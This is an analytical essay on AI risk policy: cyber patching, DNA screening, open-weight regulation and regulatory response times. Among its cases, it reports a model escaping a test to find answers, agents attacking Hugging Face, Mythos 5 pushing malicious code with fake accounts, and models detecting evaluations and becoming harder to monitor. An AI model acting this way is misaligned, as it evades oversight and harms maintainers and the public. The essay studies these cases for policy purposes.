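The victims included a university hospital, and the government promised emergency measures on 30 October, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). By then the number of reports had risen every month since June. Security experts quoted in News On Japan's *Cyberattacks Hit Japanese Police and Businesses* said slow decisions within organisations had let the damage spread.

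### Patching a hospital without breaking it

On 1 December the NCSC urged organisations to expose less of their technology to the internet and to install patches within hours. Two AI models had just solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

A hospital would struggle to patch its software within hours. Before updating the software that runs its scanners, it should check that the new version still works with its patient records, and it may have only a few technicians to do this. If it skips the check, the update could stop the scanners just as an attack could. In November 2026 the US director of national intelligence attributed an outage at the National Security Agency to a rush to patch flaws that AI had found, according to the Associated Press. A small hospital or water company is likely to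 find rapid patching harder than an intelligence agency does.

The pressure to patch software quickly will grow. From January 2027, Anthropic plans to give software maintainers 30 days to work on a serious flaw before it publishes the technical details, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Even if the maintainers meet that deadline, every hospital using the software still has to install the patch.

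A hospital can avoid some of this dilemma by disconnecting the scanner from the internet immediately and installing the patch after testing it. It can also rehearse working without its network, so that treatment continues after a bad patch or a successful attack. These steps require planning and staff time, but they protect against many flaws, including ones nobody has found yet.

### Biosecurity before and after an outbreak

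Someone who wants to build a pathogen will often need to order DNA from a supplier. Suppliers that screen orders compare each requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and check who the customer is. If an order matches part of the smallpox virus, staff can ask for proof of legitimate research and refuse to fill the order. The screening works whether the customer got the idea from an AI model or a textbook.

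An attacker might look for a DNA supplier that doesn't screen orders, or split an order among several suppliers. In 2025 Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that screening software missed many of them. The researchers worked with the software's makers on a fix, which caught most of the redesigned toxins but not all. AI may also help suppliers. *To defend against malicious AI* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) proposes training defensive models to spot malicious DNA designs.

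Rules on screening DNA orders have been weak in the United States and Britain, and neither country's policy required every supplier to screen every order. Under a 2024 framework that followed President Biden's AI order, American researchers with federal funding were to buy DNA only from suppliers that screened orders. In May 2025 President Trump told officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Britain published screening guidance in October 2024 but did not make it compulsory.

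If screening fails, health authorities need to find the outbreak quickly, for example by testing wastewater or samples from hospital patients. If infections double every three days, authorities who detect the outbreak nine days sooner start responding when there are one-eighth as many infections. Stockpiled masks and protective clothing can keep hospital staff working while scientists develop a vaccine. These measures would also help in a natural pandemic, so they are worth paying for even if AI never helps anyone build a weapon.

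### How much time does an adaptation buffer give?

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". The first model that can help a novice attack a power grid may need a huge computing cluster, but the cost of matching it falls quickly, and a similar model may run on a gaming computer within a couple of years. A government that tried to keep the capability scarce forever would have to watch a growing number of people, with declining success.

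Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the wide release of a capability, and researchers can get better at forecasting it. Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous skill in January and an open-weight model matches it in July. Defenders have six months to prepare. If tests had predicted the skill the previous October, defenders would have nine months. If open-weight developers also delayed release from July to October, defenders would have a year.

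Limits on access can gain a few months, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their reply to Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute that this period would be hard to extend. Longer limits would require licences for developers and controls on open models, and they could still fail if a single breakthrough made training cheaper.

At the pace the Glasswing figures show for May to November, three extra months would bring roughly 290 more patches, against a backlog of almost 4,500. That seems a small gain, although it would be more useful if maintainers fixed the most dangerous flaws first. With more engineers, they could also do more in the same time, so investment in defence strengthens the case for a short delay. Toner supports combining a limited delay with urgent preparation.

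### Who pays, and who does the work?

The known commitments are small compared with the needs governments have stated. Anthropic committed $100 million in usage credits to Glasswing. The credits help partners find flaws but don't pay hospital technicians to install the patches. In 2021 Congress provided $1 billion over four years for state and local government cybersecurity. Divided equally among roughly 90,000 local governments, that is less than $3,000 each per year. In 2024 the Biden administration asked for $1.3 billion for hospital cybersecurity, which Congress did not approve.

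Pandemic defences have also been underfunded. A 2021 White House plan put the cost of preparing properly at about $65 billion over seven to ten years, but Congress did not provide money on that scale. Climate policy is a more encouraging comparison. Bernardi and colleagues cite an OECD estimate that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation.

Governments might spend more on resilience if they saw it as a competitive advantage. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) argues that a country that adopts advanced AI later but loses less to accidents and attacks could overtake the country that developed it first.

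Resilience requires capable government as well as money. The US federal government would have to pass laws, fund programmes, coordinate agencies and get warnings quickly to thousands of organisations. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that it is not known for doing this kind of work well, and they blame vetoes and procedures that have accumulated over decades. They suspect that restrictions look attractive partly because a president can impose them on a few companies without Congress. They would still rather repair ordinary policymaking, and they warn that governments that neglect resilience now may later be forced into harsher and less effective measures.

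This seriously weakens their argument, because a government that chooses resilience over restrictions and can't deliver it may leave the public with neither. Toner replies that much of the work doesn't depend on Washington, because states, local governments and companies can all contribute. Their contributions help, but the organisations that most need protection often have the least money and expertise. Protecting every hospital also requires thousands of organisations to act, while a single agency can block a model's release.

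### Failures that resilience cannot absorb

Resilience works best when the damage is limited and people can repair it. A hospital can restore stolen or corrupted records from a backup, but a stockpile cannot undo deaths that occur before a vaccine arrives. Bernardi and colleagues warn that some harms could become permanent if left unchecked even briefly.

Losing control of an advanced AI is the hardest case for resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor say that defences against misuse would also help here, and for weaker systems they are probably right. Hugging Face's security team, for example, stopped OpenAI's agents without knowing whether a person had sent them. But the remedies Bernardi and colleagues suggest for harmful AI decision-makers include removing them from power, which assumes that people still can. Toner says adaptation is much less promising against AI takeover than against misuse,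 because humanity has no experience of controlling machines more capable than itself.

Toner is also pessimistic about a period in which AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive together. Defences that look adequate against each threat alone may depend on the same people. If a cyberattack shut down a hospital's network during an epidemic, hospital staff would have to treat a surge of patients using paper records, and the technicians who could restore the network might be ill.

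## What can regulators still do once model weights are public?

Hospitals and companies can prepare for attacks that use an AI model, but nobody can switch off a model whose weights are public. Most remedies for a dangerous model depend on the developer hosting it, which means the model runs on computers the developer controls and users receive only its answers. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI could shut down the models responsible because nobody else had copies.

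A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up this control. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, cites the French company Mistral, which released a model through BitTorrent in 2023. BitTorrent users pass files directly to each other, so no single company could take the model down. Users can also remove a released model's built-in safeguards.

| What the developer might want to do | Hosted model | Public weights |
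|---|---|---|
| Fix a flaw | Updates the model for everyone at once | Publishes a new version, which users may ignore |
| Spot misuse | Monitors requests | Sees nothing that happens on other people's computers |
| Stop a dangerous user | Closes the account | Has no account to close |
| Withdraw the model | Switches it off | Can't reach the downloaded copies |

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in late July 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that in August the model escaped a test environment to find the answers online. Moonshot could have suspended its own service while it investigated, but the downloaded copies would have kept running. In economic models of waiting, learning first is most valuable when a choice is irreversible, as publishing weights is.

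### The Commerce Department decides to watch

In July 2024 NTIA advised against restricting open weights for now. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, is perhaps the clearest example in AI policy of making regulation depend on evidence. NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out in future. It recommended that the government collect evidence on open and closed models, compare it with specified thresholds, and act if the risks of openness came to substantially outweigh the benefits. It argued that a ban would cut off research that could supply the missing evidence.

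NTIA applied a test of marginal risk. A risk counts against publishing a model's weights only if it is greater than the risk from all of these:

- similar models with closed weights
- smaller AI models and other technology, such as search engines
- open models that people can already download

Suppose a new open model gives good advice on breaking into hospital networks. Publishing its weights adds little risk if hosted models give the same advice to anyone who asks, but it adds a real risk if they refuse or their developers ban people who ask. Even then, restricting the new model would protect almost nobody if last month's open model was just as helpful.

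Comparing a new model only with existing open models can miss risk that builds up over several releases. If each model is slightly more dangerous than the one before, no single release adds much risk, but ten together might. NTIA recognized part of this problem and warned that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to release another.

Fixed thresholds would help, and NTIA's report sketches some for a model that helps people make a weapon. The thresholds depend on how much training a user would still need and how hard the materials are to buy. If someone with a master's degree could make the weapon with materials from a specialist supplier that faces no legal restrictions, the government should consider restricting the models or the materials. If the law tightly controlled the supplier, the government would not act until the model could help someone with less training.

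NTIA conceded that the evidence for restricting a model might appear only after its release. As a partial solution, it proposed watching closed models, because open ones tend to match them later. It called this lag the "policymaking runway".

### Did the government build the monitoring?

According to NTIA, the US government in 2024 could not monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively. Since then, another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has tested several open models. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

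The monitoring also worked fairly well for Kimi K3. Moonshot offered the model as a hosted service on 16 July, and a week later, before the weights came out, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute published a joint evaluation. It found Kimi K3 significantly worse at hacking than other frontier models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). In 41 tasks involving flaws in part of the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, whereas the strongest comparison models did so in an average of 20, TechInformed reports. The hosting arrangement limited which tests the two institutes could run.

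The rest of the system looks much weaker. According to a letter from Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days in April, and the next director resigned in July. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says that the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments in June. A letter released by Senator Budd's office (2026) raised similar reports with the White House. The halt can't have been complete, because the Kimi K3 evaluation appeared a month later.

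The testing framework that the White House showed to companies in August covers only closed American models. Open models might face review later if their capabilities jump, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). NTIA wanted a trigger of this kind, but the White House did not plan to publish the framework, so outsiders cannot tell how large a jump would lead to review. The United States has followed NTIA's advice to leave open models unrestricted much more closely than its advice to prepare for restricting them.

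### How much warning do closed models give?

In late 2026, regulators have roughly two to seven months to prepare between a closed model reaching a given level of ability and an open-weight model matching it, depending on what one measures. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a general index of ability. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open model, on 4 November, a closed model had reached the same score 64 days earlier. The strongest American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December. Epoch AI, a research organisation, puts the average gap since January at four months on a different index.

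The gap in hacking ability seems to be longer. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in July, found that the best open models performed like closed ones released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which examines the newer GLM-5.3, puts the gap at six to seven months, so it isn't clear that the gap is still shrinking.

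Public tests may make open models look closer to closed models than they are, perhaps because developers can train for the tests. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of eight to ten months on tests with private questions, but only four to six months on public ones.

In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had ever measured. Given a gap of six to seven months between closed and open models, a regulator who noticed these jumps in April could expect an open model to match them in October or November. This is a rough guide, since UK AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open models would repeat the jumps.

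Regulators could get more warning than these figures suggest. Raschka points out that labs may reach a given score with private models before they release anything. If developers had to report dangerous abilities when they first found them, regulators could start preparing then.

### Releasing in stages and filtering the training data

A developer can release a model in stages, such as to selected researchers, then as a hosted service, and finally as public weights. Until the weights are public, the developer can withdraw the model. Moonshot hosted Kimi K3.1 Pro for 12 days before publishing the weights. That was long enough for a quick evaluation like the one of Kimi K3, but research on how a model affects society usually takes weeks or months, and sometimes years, according to work NTIA cites. A hosted stage also shows only how people use the model with its safeguards on, so evaluators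 need to test it with the safeguards off to find out what publication would add.

Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data so the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers filtered out text about dangerous biology and trained models on the rest. The models resisted long attempts to restore the missing knowledge, and their abilities in unrelated subjects did not noticeably suffer. But they could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it with a question.

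Filtering did less to limit hacking skills. Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, then ran its own test of whether the model could exploit real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts removed only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. One likely reason is that hacking draws on general programming skill, which developers want to keep, while knowledge of particular pathogens is easier to separate from the rest of biology.

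Moonshot said it made the cuts so that the model would not advance what freely available models can do. It seems to have succeeded, since DeepSeek's model scored higher. By NTIA's test, the released version therefore added little marginal risk in this area, while the unfiltered version would have added more. But freely available models can improve quickly. In July Moonshot's best open model solved a third of these tasks, and by October a score of 81% was no longer a record.

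### Hosts, users and targets

Once a model's weights are public, regulators can still act on the companies that run it for others. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would fill about 1.4 terabytes of memory even at half a byte each. Few people own a computer with that much memory, so most users have to rent access. A law could require hosting companies to watch for misuse, ban abusive customers or refuse to run a particular model.

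US officials considered letting companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Colleagues who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked the idea, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). The administration also discussed stopping American cloud companies from doing business with Chinese developers of open models, but backed off after protests from Silicon Valley, The Decoder reports.

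Hosting rules would not reach a company in another country or a criminal with enough computers, and they would become less useful as smaller models gained the same skills. Khawam (2026) similarly argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

Courts can hold users liable too. If a bank's AI agent runs on an open model and harms customers, the customers can sue the bank, and in California the bank could not defend itself by arguing that the agent acted autonomously. The bank therefore has a reason to test the model and add its own safeguards. Criminals are harder to deter with liability because a downloaded copy may leave no logs to trace them by.

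Regulators would also need to know which businesses use which models. The US government has discussed making companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. A disclosure rule that also covered American models would be more useful for safety, because a flaw in an American model can do as much damage as one in a Chinese model.

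Protecting the systems that attackers target works against every copy of a model, but open models leave less time to do it. When a software project publishes a fix, attackers can study it to learn about the flaw it repairs. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update. Browser makers can respond by delivering fixes to users sooner after publishing them.

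### The case for leaving models open

Restricting open models would also sacrifice benefits, including lower prices. UK AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, tasks that both models always solved cost $15.17 each with the closed model Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 each with the open model GLM-5.2. According to CEPA, nearly 200 startups told the US administration that Chinese open models had become critical for small developers that could not afford frontier ones. NTIA says open models can also make products less dependent on a few companies' models, though a very popular open model could create the same dependence.

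Open weights also help researchers, who can examine a model's internals and repeat experiments on a version that no company can change or retire. UK AISI needs access to weights for some of its safety research. Other users want a model that works without a connection to its developer. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose disease in cassava plants with a model small enough to run on a phone with no signal.

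Defenders use open models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend against the July attack, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. An open model lets a victim investigate a break-in without sending the evidence to an outside AI company, and in this case one such company turned out to be responsible. Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a research organisation, calls this overstated, because a hospital can't adapt as fast as a ransomware gang, which can change tactics in a week.

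Hugging Face is a favourable example because it had skilled staff who already worked with open models. The case also doesn't show that defenders need the most dangerous models to be open, since Hugging Face found GLM-5.2 useful even though the model was months behind the best closed models at hacking.

### What has to come before release

A regulator that waits for evidence can usually allow a product and respond to what happens. With open weights, some decisions have to come earlier:

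- what dangerous material to leave out of the training data
- whether the model, tested without its safeguards, is more dangerous than anything already public
- how long to host the model before publishing its weights, and who may test it in that time
- who can stop publication if the results are bad

Evidence can still guide all of these decisions, but it has to come from tests and from experience with closed models. Harm done by the open model can only inform decisions about later models and defences. Regulators could require a full review only for models that might exceed existing open ones in some dangerous ability, which would let most open releases go ahead without delay. In the United States, even this limited requirement might be challenged in court, because some people argue that the First Amendment protects publishing weights.

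Limits in one country also achieve little if developers elsewhere publish anyway, as NTIA acknowledged. If the United States had blocked Amazon's Ergo on 1 December, criminals could still have downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had been public for almost four weeks and scored higher on Raschka's index. The block would have deprived Americans of a useful open model while giving them almost no protection.

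This objection is weaker for a model that is ahead of every open one. On 3 December the closed model Claude Fable 5.2 led the same index with 368 points, against 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. If an American company published the weights of a model that strong, everyone would gain access to abilities that no open model had. Blocking the release would delay that access until another open model caught up, probably by a few months.

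Governments have some influence over foreign developers too. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* suggests requiring all models, including Chinese open ones, to pass safety tests for access to the American market. Developers that want American customers would have a reason to comply, but a criminal could still download a model that failed. The United States would need an agreement with China, where the strongest open models now come from, to prevent the weights of such a model from being released.

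## Can regulation that waits for evidence respond in time to fast or hidden failures?

Once an open model's weights are public, a regulator's response comes too late, however quick it is. With other failures there is some time to act. Waiting for evidence is safe only if the five steps from failure to remedy take less time than the harm takes to become irreversible:

detection + attribution + decision + action + effect < time until the harm is irreversible

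Suppose criminals use a hosted AI agent to break into a hospital's network, and need 30 days to destroy both its records and its backups. The hospital notices after 10 days, and investigators take another 15 to identify the model. The regulator takes 5 days to decide, the developer takes 1 to cut the criminals off, and the attack ends 2 days later. The attack therefore lasts 33 days, long enough to destroy the backups. If the regulator decided in 1 day, the attack would end on day 29 and the backups would survive. But if the hospital took 20 days to notice, even an instant decision would come too late.

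If the trigger were a test result ten days before the first break-in, the same response could take up to 40 days.

### How long do responses take?

One of the best measurements of regulatory delay comes from a workplace safety report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) found that the 58 significant standards the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued between 1981 and 2010 took an average of seven years and nine months to complete. The times ranged from 15 months to about 19 years.

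These figures mostly cover the decision step. GAO measured from when OSHA publicly began work on a standard to when it published the final rule. The full response lag also includes the time before OSHA took up the hazard and the time employers needed to comply.

Officials and outside experts blamed procedural requirements, changing priorities and strict review by the courts. Nine of the standards had deadlines set by Congress or a court and took 55 months on average. Deadlines seem to help, but Congress may set them mainly for hazards that people already understand, and it excused at least three of the nine standards from some procedures.

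OSHA is slower than other agencies. The Washington Times (2012) reported that it took about 50% longer than the Environmental Protection Agency and at least twice as long as the Transportation Department. Those figures imply that the EPA still took roughly five years and the Transportation Department up to four. OSHA can also issue emergency standards, but it issued none between 1983 and GAO's report because it found it hard to gather the evidence the law demands.

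Responses that need no new rule are much faster. OpenAI stopped its tests nine days after its agents entered Hugging Face, and Waymo installed its first school-bus fix in 56 days.

### What happens to AI in the meantime?

A rule based on evidence about today's models will apply to later ones. The evaluation organisation METR tracks models' progress with a "time horizon", the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(t/3.6) over a lag of t months.

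| Response | Lag | Growth in task length by then |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stops its tests | 9 days | 6% |
| Waymo installs its first school-bus fix | 56 days | About 40% |
| The FDA withdraws Avastin's breast cancer approval, counted from its proposal | 11 months | About 8 times |
| OSHA's fastest standard | 15 months | About 18 times |
| A California incident leads to a new law through the annual summary | 2 years | About 100 times |

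The best public models can now handle tasks of up to 27 hours. Eight times that is more than five weeks of full-time work, and 100 times is more than a year. A regulator might study an agent that does a day's work unsupervised and require a person to check the results each evening. By the time the rule takes effect, companies may be using agents on month-long projects that produce far more work each day than one person could check in an evening.

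The calculation assumes that the trend continues, which becomes less plausible over longer periods. Over OSHA's average of 93 months, the same formula gives a factor of about 60 million, which is not a credible forecast. Over a year or two, the doubling time looks fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler (2026), changed how METR's data treat human completion times, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. A change of that size would turn the eightfold growth into growth of between 7 and 10.5 times.

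Making a task ten times longer does not always make it harder by the same amount. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks. The relationship between length and difficulty looked much steadier for tasks longer than half an hour, so the finding is mainly a reason to distrust older parts of the time-horizon trend.

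Progress on METR's tasks may not carry over to other work, since most of the tasks have answers that a computer can check. Models do less well where success takes judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, for instance, its staff found none of the results useful, though the newest models came closer than those from a year earlier.

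Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates based on METR's chart with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's. A constant gap would not change the doubling time, but Naam finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the chart implied. If task length in real work doubled only once a year, then after an 11-month response, systems would be handling tasks about twice as long, instead of eight times as long.

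The pace could also increase. Newsroom America reports that a METR study of Anthropic suggested AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress there. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). If the doubling time for task length fell to 1.8 months, task length would grow almost 70-fold in 11 months.

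A regulator that takes a year or more to act should expect its evidence to describe systems much less capable than the ones it will be regulating. Task length isn't a measure of danger, though, so being able to work eight times longer doesn't make a model eight times more harmful.

### Thirty thousand clean tests

Some failures give no sign at first, so nobody can say how long they will take to detect. It is possible to test for them in advance, but ruling out a rare failure takes a very large number of tests.

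If a system fails with probability p in each trial, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. For a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, that chance drops to 5% after about 30,000 trials, so a regulator who sees 30,000 trials without a failure can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 10,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the number of trials needed is about three divided by the rate. If one failure occurs, the regulator needs about 47,000 trials for the same confidence.

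Even a system that passes could fail often in use. If people give it 10 million tasks a day, a failure rate just under 1 in 10,000 means almost 1,000 failures a day. To lower the bound to one in a million, the regulator would need 3 million trials without a failure, and it might have to start again after a major update to the model.

The bound also holds only if the tests resemble real use. Thirty thousand tests on tidy, invented hospital records provide little evidence of how an agent handles messy real ones, and none of how it handles a criminal who keeps rewording a request until the agent fails.

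Evaluation awareness makes this worse. Suppose a model recognises nine in ten trials as tests and behaves well in those, regardless of how it would behave in use. Then only 3,000 of the 30,000 trials are informative, and the bound weakens to 1 in 1,000. If the model recognises every test, the trials give no bound.

This is a practical problem for today's models. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models before release, describes a recent model that very often suspected it was being evaluated. OpenAI also says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Unrealistic data or tool responses can give a test away, so more realistic test environments should help. A model that suspects a test doesn't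 necessarily behave differently, but a regulator who sees only good behaviour can't tell whether the model would have behaved the same way without that suspicion.

One alternative is to watch models doing real work, where there is no test to recognise. Developers often use a second AI model to review an agent's actions and written reasoning. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening too, some faster than expected.

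Evaluators can also start testing before a model is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. It proposes giving outside evaluators the same access as a developer's employees. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it is trying to become such an evaluator, but the argument fits the facts of the attack.

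### Harms that never become an incident

Harms with no clear beginning, such as growing dependence on chatbots, can also stay hidden. Gomez and colleagues call them "standing conditions". Incident rules handle them badly. A rule that requires a distinct event is never triggered, while a rule that counts any sign of the harm is always triggered, so officials learn nothing from it.

Their proposed remedy, watching for an abnormal rise, is hard to apply while companies measure different things. OpenAI counts users who show signs of a mental health emergency, whereas Anthropic examined 1.5 million Claude conversations for "disempowerment potential", roughly the risk that relying on the AI weakens a person's judgment. Anthropic found severe cases in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations, but they became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Nobody can add these figures together or use them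 to tell which company's product is worse.

A regulator could still usefully open an inquiry after a rise like the one Anthropic found, because it could ask for an explanation without proving that the chatbot harmed any particular person.

### Which instruments suit which failures?

Speed here means how soon the harm becomes irreversible, and a failure is visible if someone outside the developer is likely to notice it.

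| | Visible | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow** | Example: robotaxis pass stopped school buses. Incident reports, sector regulators and liability have time to work. | Example: a chatbot makes some users more depressed. Regulators need data from developers, comparisons between groups of users, and agreed limits on warning signs. |
| **Fast** | Example: an agent spreads ransomware through hospitals. Existing shutdown powers, backups and rehearsed plans can limit the damage. Liability can only deter. | Example: a model that passed its tests sabotages the power grid it helps to run. Developers and operators have to contain it, monitor it and limit its permissions beforehand. |

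The case for waiting for evidence is strongest when failures are slow and visible, and weakest when they are fast and hidden. If the power grid were sabotaged, backups and manual controls would still help, but a regulator that had waited for the sabotage before imposing any limits would have acted too late.

Regulators can also change where a failure falls in the table. Monitoring makes hidden failures visible, and staged release slows the spread of fast ones. Both cost much less than a ban. But someone has to require these measures, or persuade developers to adopt them, before anyone knows whether a particular model needs them.

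### Will smaller failures come first?

Optimists reply that fast, hidden disasters are mostly imaginary. They say that real failures develop gradually, that smaller ones come first as warnings, and that organisations adopt new technology too slowly for a flaw to do enormous damage at once. Narayanan and Kapoor make a version of this argument when they say they expect people not to trust AI with major tasks until it has done minor ones well.

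Events in 2026 partly support the view that regulators can wait for evidence and still respond in time. In July, UK AISI found that models in its hacking tests had acted against real people outside the tests. In the worst case, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. Nobody suffered real-world harm, and the discovery led UK AISI to pause its riskiest tests, tighten internet access and add live monitoring. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute resumed most of its work around 1 October, about two months after it found the problem.

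UK AISI could move quickly because it ran the tests itself. Warnings do less when the people who receive them need a new rule before they can act. According to a statement from the Senate HELP Committee, which oversees labour policy, the US Chemical Safety Board urged OSHA to regulate combustible dust, but OSHA had still not issued a rule nearly six years later. Two years after the board's warning, exploding sugar dust killed 14 workers at a refinery in Georgia, and three years after that, a series of iron dust explosions killed five more. Optimists count on smaller failures like the early explosions to serve as warnings, but a warning helps only if there is enough time to respond before the next disaster.

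Regulators may also get no warning when they most need it. A model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test may produce few small failures before a large one. Nobody has shown that a model has done this in order to cause a disaster later, but a record with few incidents would look the same whether or not a model was doing so.

Slow adoption is a protection in some places. A hospital takes months to let an agent change its records, and the weaker results on judgment suggest that many organisations will be right to hold back. But models become available much faster than organisations come to trust them. Anthropic released its Fable 5 model on 9 June 2026, and three days later described it as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Criminals can use a model without waiting for institutional approval, and a developer can use a new model internally before anyone else has it, as OpenAI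 did with the unreleased model that attacked Hugging Face.

The optimists are therefore probably right that regulation based on evidence of harm can respond in time to most failures. Their argument is weakest for misuse and for what happens inside AI companies, because neither depends on cautious customers adopting the technology.

### The government switches off Fable 5

The US government has shown that it can act within days. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 chose voluntary review, but only ten days later the Commerce Department turned to export controls, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

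On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend access to Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including those it employed. The company could not reliably identify its users' nationalities, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone.

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein explains the probable legal route in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). The Commerce Department can send a company a letter that imposes a licence requirement at once, without the public consultation that a new rule requires. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. It did not publish its legal basis, and it is far from clear that using a model over the internet counts as an export.

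The two sides gave very different accounts of the evidence. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had shown how to get around Fable's safeguards and make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It also says that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and that this had exposed a few minor, known flaws that other public models could find.

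If Anthropic was right, Fable added little risk in this respect and the shutdown protected almost nobody. But the company had an interest in playing down the problem, and outsiders could not see the evidence. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that the government lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic added more safeguards. This is consistent with a real weakness, but also with a government that wanted a reason to back down.

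The main legal objection is about due process. The law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka notes that the order took effect with no administrative process and no time to go to court. Rozenshtein calls the letter "standardless" and points to the politics around it. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic, the defence secretary celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking capabilities.

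People who disagree about regulation shared this concern. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that every model has flaws that need patching, and asks whether the government may now switch off a model each time somebody reports one. *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, a Transformer article by a supporter of AI oversight, calls export control the "fastest and least answerable instrument" the government had. CEPA points out that the shutdown also took a tool away from people defending networks.

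On the timing condition, the order shows that decision and action can take only hours when the developer hosts the model and the legal power already exists. It provides less evidence about detection. The government previewed the model before its release, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), but it was an outside partner that reported the weakness that led to the order.

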